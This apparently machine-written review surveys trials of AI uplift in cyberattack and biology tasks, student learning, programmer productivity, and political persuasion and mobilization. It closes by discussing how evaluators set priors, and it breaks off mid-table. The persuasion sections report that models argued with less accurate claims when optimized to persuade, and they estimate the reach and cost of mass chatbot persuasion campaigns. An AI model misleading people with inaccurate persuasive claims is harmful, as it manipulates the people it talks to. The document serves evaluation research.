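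An AI system can also carry out many steps of a cyberattack itself, which makes the usual comparison between people with and without AI less informative. If a model does better alone than with a novice, as often happened on the biology questions, a trial of assisted novices will underestimate what an attacker could achieve by leaving the work to the model. Trials of AI assistance with cyberattacks should therefore include a third group, in which the model works alone.

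## How much has AI helped people study and work?

Students have gained less from AI than novices did on the screen-based biology questions, and the results for work are more mixed. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) pooled 14 randomized trials and found that students who studied with AI scored 0.19 SD higher on later tests taken without it, nearly twice the median effect in education trials. In software development, field studies have found that AI raises output by 14% to 51%, but one trial found that it slowed experienced programmers.

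### Early reviews and stricter ones

A year earlier, in May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a meta-analysis of 51 studies of ChatGPT, according to NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado. They reported a much larger average effect on learning, 0.87 SD, and GovTech quotes their advice that governments promote ChatGPT in schools and universities. The journal retracted the paper in April 2026. In the *Retraction Note*, the editor cited discrepancies pointed out by Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic. A critique titled *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* describes numerous errors in the data that Wang and Fan took from the original studies.

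The 0.87 figure should therefore carry no weight, but other reviews also report large effects. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI in mathematics learning updated every two months, reported an average effect of 0.52 SD in November, down from 0.57 in an earlier version. Its 37 studies averaged about 164 participants.

Contractor and Reyes got a much lower figure because they included only trials with at least 50 students, a control group without AI, and a final test that everyone took without AI. The 95% confidence interval for their average is 0.08 to 0.29 SD. Smaller trials in this group still reported larger effects, with a simple average of 0.30 SD for the five trials with up to 110 students and 0.09 SD for the four with more than 500. Nine trials are too few to establish a pattern, but small trials also report larger effects in education research generally.

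### Trials lasting hours or weeks

The best-known disappointing result comes from a trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes the design. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute math practice sessions. One group used GPT-4 in a form much like ordinary ChatGPT, a second used a version that gave hints but withheld answers, and a third had only textbooks and notes.

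Students with ordinary GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems than the control group but scored 17% lower on the test, which they took without AI. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems but did no better on the test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. The effects on test scores were −0.19 standard deviations for ordinary GPT-4 and −0.01 for the version that gave hints.

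Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, had a much better result with 194 physics students at Harvard, who learned more in less time from a custom AI tutor than from a class with experienced instructors. The tutor followed the same activities as the class. KQED reports that Kestin gave it the feedback notes prepared for the lesson and told it to make students try each problem first. The trial covered only two carefully prepared lessons, on surface tension and fluid flow, in two consecutive weeks, so a school that simply gives students a chatbot shouldn't expect the same result.

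Ordinary chatbots can help too. In their own experiment, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI, mostly GPT-4o, scored 0.28 SD higher on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 SD higher on a test a week later, both taken without AI. The second result narrowly missed statistical significance. These are the effects of being allowed to use AI. About two thirds of those students used it, and the immediate effect of use was 0.41 SD. The AI group also broke the rules of the first test more often, though nobody broke the rules of the second. Leaving out everyone who admitted to breaking the rules cuts the immediate effect to 0.15 SD, but that comparison is no longer fully randomized.

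In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues randomly assigned 759 secondary school students either to practise English with Microsoft Copilot in teacher-guided after-school sessions or to a control group without AI. The effect was 0.24 SD on an English test and 0.21 SD on the school's regular end-of-term exam, both taken without AI. The exam result is impressive because the exam wasn't designed around the programme. Some of the gain may come from extra hours of English rather than from Copilot.

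AI can also help students indirectly, by advising their tutors. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) tests a system that suggests what human tutors could say to schoolchildren during lessons. Children whose tutors had the system were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic, which would be about 0.09 SD if the success rate without it were near 50%. The researchers roughly estimate that a full year of such tutoring would raise standardized test scores by only 0.024 SD, but the system costs about $20 per tutor per year.

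### Whole terms and larger samples

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, November 2026) provides evidence from whole terms. The trial involved 42 instructors and 7,200 students, mainly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, including practice tutors and role-play exercises. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or at least a term later, and compared how much each group's scores changed from previous years. All the exams were supervised and taken without AI.

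Scores rose by 0.32 SD in the analysis of individual students and by 0.26 SD in the analysis of class averages. The second estimate seems more reliable because the class averages included everyone, whereas students in the AI classes could refuse to share their individual scores, and those who refused may have done worse. The confidence interval for the second estimate runs from 0.02 to 0.51 SD, so the true effect could be negligible or very large.

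There are other reasons for caution. The team excluded ten of the 54 remaining class-terms (one class in one term) because students could have used AI in the exams. This was sensible but not in the preregistered plan. Instructors chose their outcome measures before random assignment, but they knew which classes had AI while teaching. The team also divided the effect by the spread of scores within each class, which may inflate it. Li and colleagues cite another randomized university trial, by Jing Liu and colleagues (2026), which found that an AI tutor built into courses had a negative effect.

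Google's LearnLM team tested its own product in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, the treated classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their lessons. Among 1,423 students, this raised scores on a test taken without AI by 0.26 SD. The team preregistered the trial, which reduces the usual worry about developers evaluating their own work.

Both of these trials compare AI with ordinary teaching, so they measure the AI together with the new activities built around it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the AI better. More than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee used the same mathematics software, with or without an AI tutor, for one assignment. Among students who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, those with AI scored about 3 percentage points higher a week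 later on one type of question they had practised, or very roughly 0.07 SD. This difference was only marginally significant. On the matching question about a topic they hadn't practised, AI made essentially no difference.

Two other recent results need careful reading. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports an effect of 0.33 SD on science tests among English teenagers who revised with Medly, an AI platform. But 31% of the students never took the final test (33% of the control group and 28% of the AI group). *StudentBench* (2026) concludes that AI and human tutors produce equivalent gains on the GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate school. The researchers defined "equivalent" as a difference of less than 0.25 SD, so the gap between the two kinds of tutor could still be larger than the effect of a typical education programme.

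### Programmers who slowed down

The most surprising workplace result comes from METR. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The outcome was:

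change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Developers took 19% longer when they used AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). They knew their projects very well and had to meet high standards, so the result is weak evidence about how AI affects beginners or work on new projects.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The change in task time was −18% for the original developers (−38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero. METR believes that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

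By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. For example, AI might save 10% of the time on the tasks developers submit and 50% on the tenth of their work they hold back. The trial would then measure a saving of 10%, when the true saving is 14%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Timing became unreliable because some developers ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy.

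The first trial already had some of this selection. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. An outside reanalysis of the second trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates time savings of 5% to 25%, depending on the task and developer. It deliberately uses assumptions that favour large savings, as a test of how much selection could matter.

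### Workplace gains

Becker and colleagues summarize field studies that found 14% to 51% more output, measured in lines of code, saved changes to the code, or pull requests (changes submitted for review). Developers can raise all of these counts by writing longer code or splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The range is also not directly comparable with METR's figures, which measure time per task, because taking 18% less time per task allows about 22% more tasks per hour (1 ÷ 0.82). Laboratory experiments have found time savings of 21% and 56%, but the 56% saving was on a basic web server, which is unlike most professional programming.

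Contractor and Reyes list substantial gains in other jobs, including customer support, consulting, legal work, sales and taxi driving, so METR's first result is unlikely to be typical of work in general. But a gain for one worker can create problems for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites monitoring data on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted into 2026, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster. The data aren't from a randomized trial, so AI may not be the only cause.

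### Performance with AI and skill without it

How well people do with AI is often a poor guide to how well they do afterwards. In a trial included in Contractor and Reyes's review, Kazemitabaar and colleagues taught 69 children and teenagers to program and gave some of them Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), university students in a course on mathematical proofs had access to an AI chatbot either earlier or later in the term.

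| Group | Effect while using AI | Effect later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish students, ordinary GPT-4 | 48% more practice problems solved | −0.19 SD |
| Turkish students, hints only | 127% more practice problems solved | −0.01 SD |
| Young programmers with Codex | 1.67 SD | −0.05 SD at once, 0.41 SD after a week |
| Students in the proof course | 2.56 points on homework | −2.47 points on an exam, not significant |
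| Undergraduates allowed AI for an essay | 0.34 SD | 0.24 SD on a second essay |
| Those who had AI do the writing | 1.50 SD | −0.14 SD on a second essay |

The comparison in the last row is not randomized, because the undergraduates chose to have AI write for them. Its estimates are also imprecise, because only 9% of AI users used it solely for that purpose. Randomized evidence points in a similar direction. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered some students toward using AI to learn, for instance by withholding answers or giving advice on how to use it. Steering raised later test scores in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD.

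*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) found much larger losses. It tracked 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished their homework 30% faster, but their closed-book exam scores fell by 20% within six months. The students decided for themselves when to start, so something else, such as falling motivation, may have led them both to use AI and to learn less. But the study covers a much longer period than the trials, and the full loss on entrance exams appeared only after about two years.

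There is less evidence on what skills people keep after working with AI. Contractor and Reyes cite one experiment in which a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In another, programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar code library scored substantially worse on a later test than those who learned it without AI.

Whether to test people with or without AI depends on the decision the test will inform. An employer whose staff will always have AI can reasonably measure their output with it, while a school usually wants to know what students can do alone. For dangerous tasks, the assisted result matters more, because an attacker can keep using the model and doesn't need to learn anything.

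### What people think AI did for them

Before METR's first trial, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards they believed AI had cut the time by 20%, when it had actually increased it by 19%. Outside experts also predicted a saving, of 39% among economists and 38% among machine learning researchers. In a report on a later survey, METR (2026) warns that people struggle to accurately answer complex quantitative questions about their own gains.

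Students without AI made a similar mistake in the experiment by Contractor and Reyes. They guessed that AI would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, when the actual effect was 3.9. Students who had been allowed to use AI guessed 3.0, so experience may sometimes correct people's expectations. It didn't for METR's developers, most of whom had used AI tools for tens to hundreds of hours.

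The popularity of AI tools is also a poor guide to how much they help. In the trial across 19 universities, students who said the tools had improved their experience outnumbered those who said the tools had made it worse by 16 to 1. But overall course ratings did not improve, and fewer than half of the invited students answered the survey.

### How widely the effects vary

The 14 trials in the pooled average contain 24 estimates, which range from −0.19 to 0.86 SD. Seven are below zero. Chance accounts for some of this spread, since several trials were small, but the same model can also have different effects depending on how people use it. In one small trial with engineering students, for example, a structured set of prompts gave a gain of 0.86 SD, while unguided use of the same AI assistant gave 0.09 SD.

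But more restrictions don't always help. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 German university students got a textbook, and some also got a GPT-4-based tutor. Unrestricted access to the tutor raised scores on an exam taken without AI by 0.34 SD. Making students read alone for ten minutes first reduced the gain to a statistically insignificant 0.13 SD. The Turkish students may have done worse with unrestricted access because GPT-4 could solve their practice problems for them.

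AI can also harm people who never use it. FutureEd describes a draft paper, "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", on a Turkish trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students. One of the researchers, Alp Sungu, suspects that teachers were using AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own.

Researchers can't yet reliably predict who will benefit. Earlier workplace studies tended to find larger gains among less experienced workers, and Tutor CoPilot helped most where tutors had lower ratings. Among the patent lawyers, however, only the senior ones kept a benefit. In the trial by Li and colleagues, instructors created 33 types of AI activity, and 7,200 students were too few to show which types worked.

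## How far does AI move opinions and actions, and for how long?

Persuasion trials have found some of the largest effects in AI research with human participants. A single conversation with a leading model typically moves opinion on a policy by about 9 to 13 points out of 100. The top of that range is roughly 0.5 SD, larger than 90% of the effects in education trials. But researchers usually measure opinions within minutes of the conversation, among people they have paid to take part. Most of the effect disappears over the following months, and few people start such a conversation outside a survey.

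### What human campaigns achieve

Political campaigns provide the best record of persuasion under ordinary conditions. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analysed 49 field experiments, including nine of their own, in which American campaigns contacted voters by post, phone, advertising or door-to-door visits. In the earlier experiments, contact during the last two months of a general election changed vote choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55), or about one voter in 800. Kalla and Broockman's own experiments tested door-to-door conversations, which other research suggests are the most effective kind of contact, and the average effect was again zero.

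Contact earlier in the campaign looks more effective when researchers measure its effect immediately, with an average of 2.1 points (−0.2 to 4.5). Only three studies of early contact waited before measuring, and they found an average of −0.6 points (−2.5 to 1.4), so the early gains had apparently disappeared.

Campaigns did better on ballot measures, where people vote on a policy without a party label to guide them. Contact from a campaign moved these votes by 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.0). Kalla and Broockman argue that most voters in a general election follow their party, and that by the final weeks they have already heard any argument that might have changed their minds. Most AI trials measure views on policies, so ballot measures are a fairer comparison for them than elections between candidates.

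Political advertisements have little effect even on people who have agreed to watch them. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 Americans, in 59 experiments over eight months. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale (about 1.2 points out of 100). It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The effects varied little with the message, the sponsor, the viewer's party or the stage of the campaign. If only the significant results had been published, readers would have seen one large success and three advertisements that backfired.

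Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, had access to every test that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran with the company Swayable in 2018 and 2020, so unsuccessful tests could not go unreported. The 617 advertisements moved immediate vote choice by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race, 1.2 points in other races that year and 2.3 points in the 2018 races. Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in real campaigns. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share in a field experiment on advertisements with more than 1.1 million impressions.

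### What one conversation with AI does

Hackenburg and colleagues published the three largest AI persuasion experiments in Science in 2025. The experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues, and the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model without special training was the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which moved opinion by 11.8 points. The August 2024 version, which OpenAI had trained differently, moved it by 8.6 points.

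The team also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training in one system shifted opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The average version tested shifted them by 9.4 and 15.2 points, respectively. The researchers chose the best combination using one part of the data and measured its effect on another, which guards against chance inflating the estimate.

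Several of the methods that campaigners talk about most added little:

- Tailoring the arguments to the individual added 0.4 points.
- Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
- Instructing the model to rely on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points, with a plain instruction to be persuasive, to 10.6.
- Letting a second model pick the reply most likely to persuade, from at least a dozen candidates, added 2.3 points for open models but only about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones.

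A trial that uses a model with plain instructions may therefore underestimate, by a few points, what a determined persuader could achieve. The gains also came with lower accuracy. When GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Conversation with a model seems to persuade people more than a written message does. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and talking with the model moved it by 2.9 points more. But in an experiment described in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), personalized messages and interactive chats did no better than one generic message. The *Science* experiments deserve more weight because they were large enough to detect a 3-point difference reliably, but the advantage of conversation may depend on how the model argues.

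In experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in Nature in 2025, conversations with AI also shifted candidate preferences by more than video advertisements usually do. However, as the results above show, advertising has little effect.

### Compared with silence, or with a person

All these effects compare AI with no persuasion. A campaign that already has volunteers and advertisements needs to know how much AI adds to their effect, which can be very different.

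In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 5,198 people to watch a teacher argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition, to discuss that policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or to watch an unrelated video. Compared with the unrelated video, the teacher and the chatbot each raised the share of supporters by about 13 percentage points, so the chatbot's effect compared with a human advocate was about zero. It made no difference whether the chatbot claimed to be a person.

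A three-minute video is longer than most advertisements, so the team ran a second experiment with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It had 5,267 participants and used the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the chatbot. Across three policies, the advertisements and the chatbot won over almost exactly the same share of people. On the five-point opinion scale, the advertisements did slightly better, by 0.06 points.

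In other early comparisons, language models and people were also about equally persuasive. Across the studies that researchers had pooled by 2025, the average difference was 0.02 SD, although results varied with the model, the topic and the format. This figure compares AI with human persuaders, so a value near zero doesn't mean that AI had no effect.

More recent models have beaten strong human opponents. In 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues matched AI against five groups of people, including elite debaters and canvassers, in typed conversations about UK policies. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations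 in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

*Effects are relative to a neutral chat. The figures come from slightly different statistical models, so they do not add up exactly.*

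Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point (−0.5 to 2.5), which could be chance. No individual persuader in the debating or crowd-worker groups had an estimated effect as large as AI's average.

The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6).

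This makes the lead less general than it first appears. People speak much faster than they type, so AI's advantage could be smaller in a spoken conversation. The platform also blocked copying and pasting, which kept the human persuaders from using AI but also from using prepared answers. Chen and colleagues picked the teacher's video because it had worked well in earlier research, and typing speed doesn't limit a video. Part of the change from a tie in 2025 to a clear win in 2026 may therefore come from the different opponents rather than from better models.

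### From opinions to actions

Changing an opinion on a survey takes no effort, so researchers have begun to measure actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They counted a signature only if the person left the survey for another website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organization.

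A seven-minute conversation with AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second, compared with a neutral chat. The second experiment tested eight strategies for getting people to act. Combining them all worked best, at 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act gave 21.2 points, and presenting facts about the issue gave 16.2. Better strategies explain only part of the increase between the experiments, because the fact-based approach also improved, from 12 points in the first experiment.

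The versions of AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Both estimates are imprecise because they rest on so few points. The first is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55, and the second with an even wider range. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, so any correlation would be hard to detect.

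Two other results also suggest that the effects on opinions and on signing are separate. The amount people said they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on opinions (0.87 in the first experiment) but not with the effect on signing (−0.15). Opinions also moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already had. AI seems to have changed some people's minds and prompted others to act on views they already held.

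A trial that measures only opinions could therefore miss much of AI's influence on behaviour, particularly its ability to mobilize supporters. It would also be a poor guide to which model or strategy is best at getting people to act.

The effects on giving vary widely. In the first petition experiment, AI raised donations to the organization behind the petition by 4.9% of the bonus participants could give away. The effect was much larger in the charity experiment that Hackenburg and colleagues ran with professional canvassers. Participants who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave Save the Children 21.3 pence more of their £1 bonus than those who had a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by only 6.6 pence. Most of AI's lead came from larger gifts rather than from more people giving.

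All these actions required little sacrifice. Participants gave away money they had just received, and a signature takes a minute. The results are weak evidence of whether AI could persuade someone to make a regular donation or vote for a different party.

### How fast the effects fade

Most follow-ups show a steep fall within weeks, for human persuaders as well as for AI.

| Persuader and outcome | Immediate effect | Later effect | Delay | Share left |
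|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, policy opinions | not comparable | not comparable | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, immigration opinions (five-point scale) | 0.36 points | 0.21 points | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Teacher's video, immigration opinions (five-point scale) | 0.35 points | 0.20 points | 5 weeks | 56% |
| Leading models in 2025–26, policy opinions | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | median 10 months | about 14% |
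| Human persuaders in the same experiments | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | median 10 months | about 5% |

The share of an effect that lasts depends partly on how researchers measure it. In the immigration experiment, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained on the average of three questions, each with a five-point scale. But the gain in the share of people who supported the tuition policy fell from about 13 percentage points to 5, so only 38% of it remained. Someone who has just crossed the midpoint of the scale stops counting as a supporter after only a small shift back.

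In September 2026, ten months after the policy experiments, 2,782 of their participants rated the same issues again. AI's effect had fallen from 0.5 SD to about 0.07 SD, or 1.9 points (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, and AI's lead over them had shrunk to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). The team had not preregistered this follow-up, but participants who had talked with AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked with a person.

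The effect remaining after ten months is small, at 1.9 points, but it probably reflects a real change of mind. Some participants probably shift their answers straight after a conversation because they sense what the researchers want to hear, but they are unlikely to keep doing so that much later.

The decline also slows down. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, a shift of 12.9 points would fall to about 0.001 points after ten months, but the actual figure was more than a thousand times as large. The one-month and ten-month results come from different models and participants, but this can hardly explain such a large gap. Evaluators should therefore not extrapolate from a one-month decline in a straight line or at a constant percentage rate. It seems safer to assume that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts.

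The effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months later. When participants received a new £1 bonus, any extra giving by those who had talked with AI was within the range expected by chance. This may be because prompting someone to act once does not create a habit.

AI's effect on belief in conspiracy theories appears to last longer. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in Science in 2024 that a short conversation with AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect had not faded two months later. Later experiments found that AI still reduces such beliefs when it poses as a human expert, and that it can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories.

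The difference may be because the AI answered the specific evidence each person had given for the theory. Once someone has seen that evidence refuted, there may be little to bring the belief back, whereas people keep hearing arguments about immigration or tax in the news. Two months is also much shorter than ten, and the effect on conspiracy beliefs may not still be intact after a year.

### Winning people's attention

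Every AI effect so far was measured in people who agreed to take part in a paid study, but a campaign has to find its own audience. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that research has focused too heavily on how persuasive a message is per person and neglected how many people receive it.

Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements to recruit people for political conversations with a chatbot, and got 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one message. Offering a $1 reward made each conversation cheaper. To calculate the cost of each lasting supporter, they assumed that each conversation would have the same effect as in their survey, where about 5 percentage points of added support remained after five weeks.

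The comparison with human persuasion uses a much harsher assumption, that only 1% of the effect of the teacher's video would survive if the video ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers couldn't skip. This was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts the team asked, and the median was 14%. The last row of the table shows the same calculation with the median.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed effect after five weeks | Cost per person persuaded |
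|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement with $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |
| Human video on YouTube, lowest expert estimate | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Human video on YouTube, median expert estimate | $0.05 | 0.7 pp | $7 |

With the median estimate, the chatbot costs about seven to ten times as much as the video, rather than somewhat less. The chatbot figures also don't include any loss of effect outside the survey. Some loss seems likely, since paid survey participants engaged more with the chatbot in the transcripts than people who came through Meta did. The loss is probably smaller than for a video, because the chatbot costs count only people who typed something, while a YouTube viewer may be looking away. It would be unwise to conclude from this evidence that AI persuasion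 is already cheaper than advertising.

The number of cheap conversations available is also limited. The survey panel has about 110,000 active American users, so talking to all of them would yield only about 5,500 lasting supporters. By contrast, YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people.

### From one conversation to a whole population

The lasting effect on a population is roughly:

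population effect = share of people who converse × immediate effect × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a campaign shows the Meta advertisement with the $1 reward to 130 million American adults, about half of the total. In the trial, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw it (0.88%) typed at least two messages in a conversation. The table projects the campaign's effect from that rate. The five-week figure uses the immigration experiment, and the ten-month figure assumes that 14% of the effect remains, as in the contest with expert persuaders.

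| Stage | Calculation | People | Share of those who saw the advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a conversation | 130 million × 0.88% | 1.15 million | 0.88% |
| Added supporters at once | 1.15 million × 13% | 150,000 | 0.12% |
| Added supporters after five weeks | 1.15 million × 5% | 57,000 | 0.04% |
| Added supporters after ten months | 1.15 million × 13% × 14% | 21,000 | 0.02% |

A 13-point effect in the survey shrinks to 0.04 points in the population after five weeks. Almost all of the loss comes from people who never start a conversation. At the trial's prices, the campaign would cost about $4.2 million.

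Even these numbers are probably too high. They depend on people who answer an advertisement being as persuadable as paid participants, and on the response rate from a small university test holding for a political campaign that reaches 130 million people. Chen and colleagues call the added supporters "votes", but the experiment measured support for a tuition policy. Past human campaigns suggest that votes for candidates are much harder to change, especially close to an election. Rival campaigns with their own chatbots would reduce the effect further.

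A persuader who doesn't have to recruit anyone could win many more supporters. The main chatbots already had about 121 million daily users worldwide in March 2025, and many people discuss politics with them. Suppose 10% of the same 130 million adults had a persuasive conversation with a chatbot they already use, and it worked as well as in the immigration experiment. After five weeks, this would have added 650,000 supporters, or 0.5% of the population, more than 11 times as many as the advertisement produced. No realistic improvement in the arguments could increase the total that much. A general-purpose chatbot that answers questions would probably persuade less than one instructed to argue for a position, but the company that runs it decides how it handles politics.

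Repeated conversations could have a different effect from a single one, because people who use a chatbot every day may come to trust it, and each conversation could renew an effect that would otherwise fade. Trials of a single conversation cannot measure this. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week, but concluded that a trial would need an unrealistic number of participants to detect how the effects of several add up. Conversations with AI have larger effects than a short clip, so a trial that repeats them over several months should be more practical.

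## What effect should an evaluator expect before a trial?

An evaluator needs a separate prior for each kind of outcome, because AI's effect differs between them. Leading models from mid-2025 raised novices' scores on screen-based biology questions by about 0.8 SD but had no clear effect on finished laboratory work. Students who study with AI gain about 0.2 SD on average. Evaluators usually have only a handful of similar trials on which to base each prior.

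### Building a prior

The choice of comparable trials matters more than any later calculation. An evaluator planning to test whether AI helps novices with a month of bench work should base the expected effect on the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, even though the screen-based results are more precise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

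The evaluator then adjusts the past results to match the planned trial's outcome, delay before measurement, control group and participants, even if that trial's design is not ideal. A team that will test students on its own quiz straight after the lesson should expect a larger effect than past trials found on standardized exams. It needs to lower that estimate only when predicting something broader than quiz scores. Differences in participants can raise or lower the estimate. For example, according to the biosecurity review, people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

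These adjustments are of limited help. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) revisits an earlier collection of 635 evaluations of development programmes. Predictions of a new study's result based on the average of the other studies of the same programme and outcome were off by an average of 0.17 SD. The single most useful study characteristic typically explained only about 10% of the real variation between studies. A prior therefore has to be wide even when the comparable trials look very similar.

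The spread of a prior comes from two sources:

spread² = (variation in true effects between trials)² + (uncertainty about their average)²

Suppose a university plans a large, term-long trial of an AI tutor, with an exam that students take without AI. The pooled average from Contractor and Reyes is 0.19 SD, with a standard error of about 0.05. The four largest trials in that pool averaged only 0.09 SD, but two later trials in whole classes found about 0.26 SD, so 0.15 SD is a reasonable compromise for the centre of the prior. The individual estimates run from −0.19 to 0.86 SD. Chance explains part of that range, and 0.19 SD seems a fair guess for how much the true effects vary. Combining this with the standard error gives the prior a spread of about 0.20 SD (√(0.19² + 0.05²)). If the prior follows a bell curve, there is an 80% chance that the true effect lies between −0.10 and 0.40 SD, and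 a 22% chance that the tutor lowers scores.

The trial's estimate is harder to predict than the true effect, because it also contains chance error. With only 110 students, the 80% range for the estimate would be −0.20 to 0.50 SD. An estimate of 0.45 SD would therefore not be very surprising, although a true effect that large is unlikely.

### Can experts supply the number instead?

Before the results of the laboratory trial came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict how many participants would complete all three core tasks. Thirty of the 77 were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

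| Group | Internet only | With AI | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
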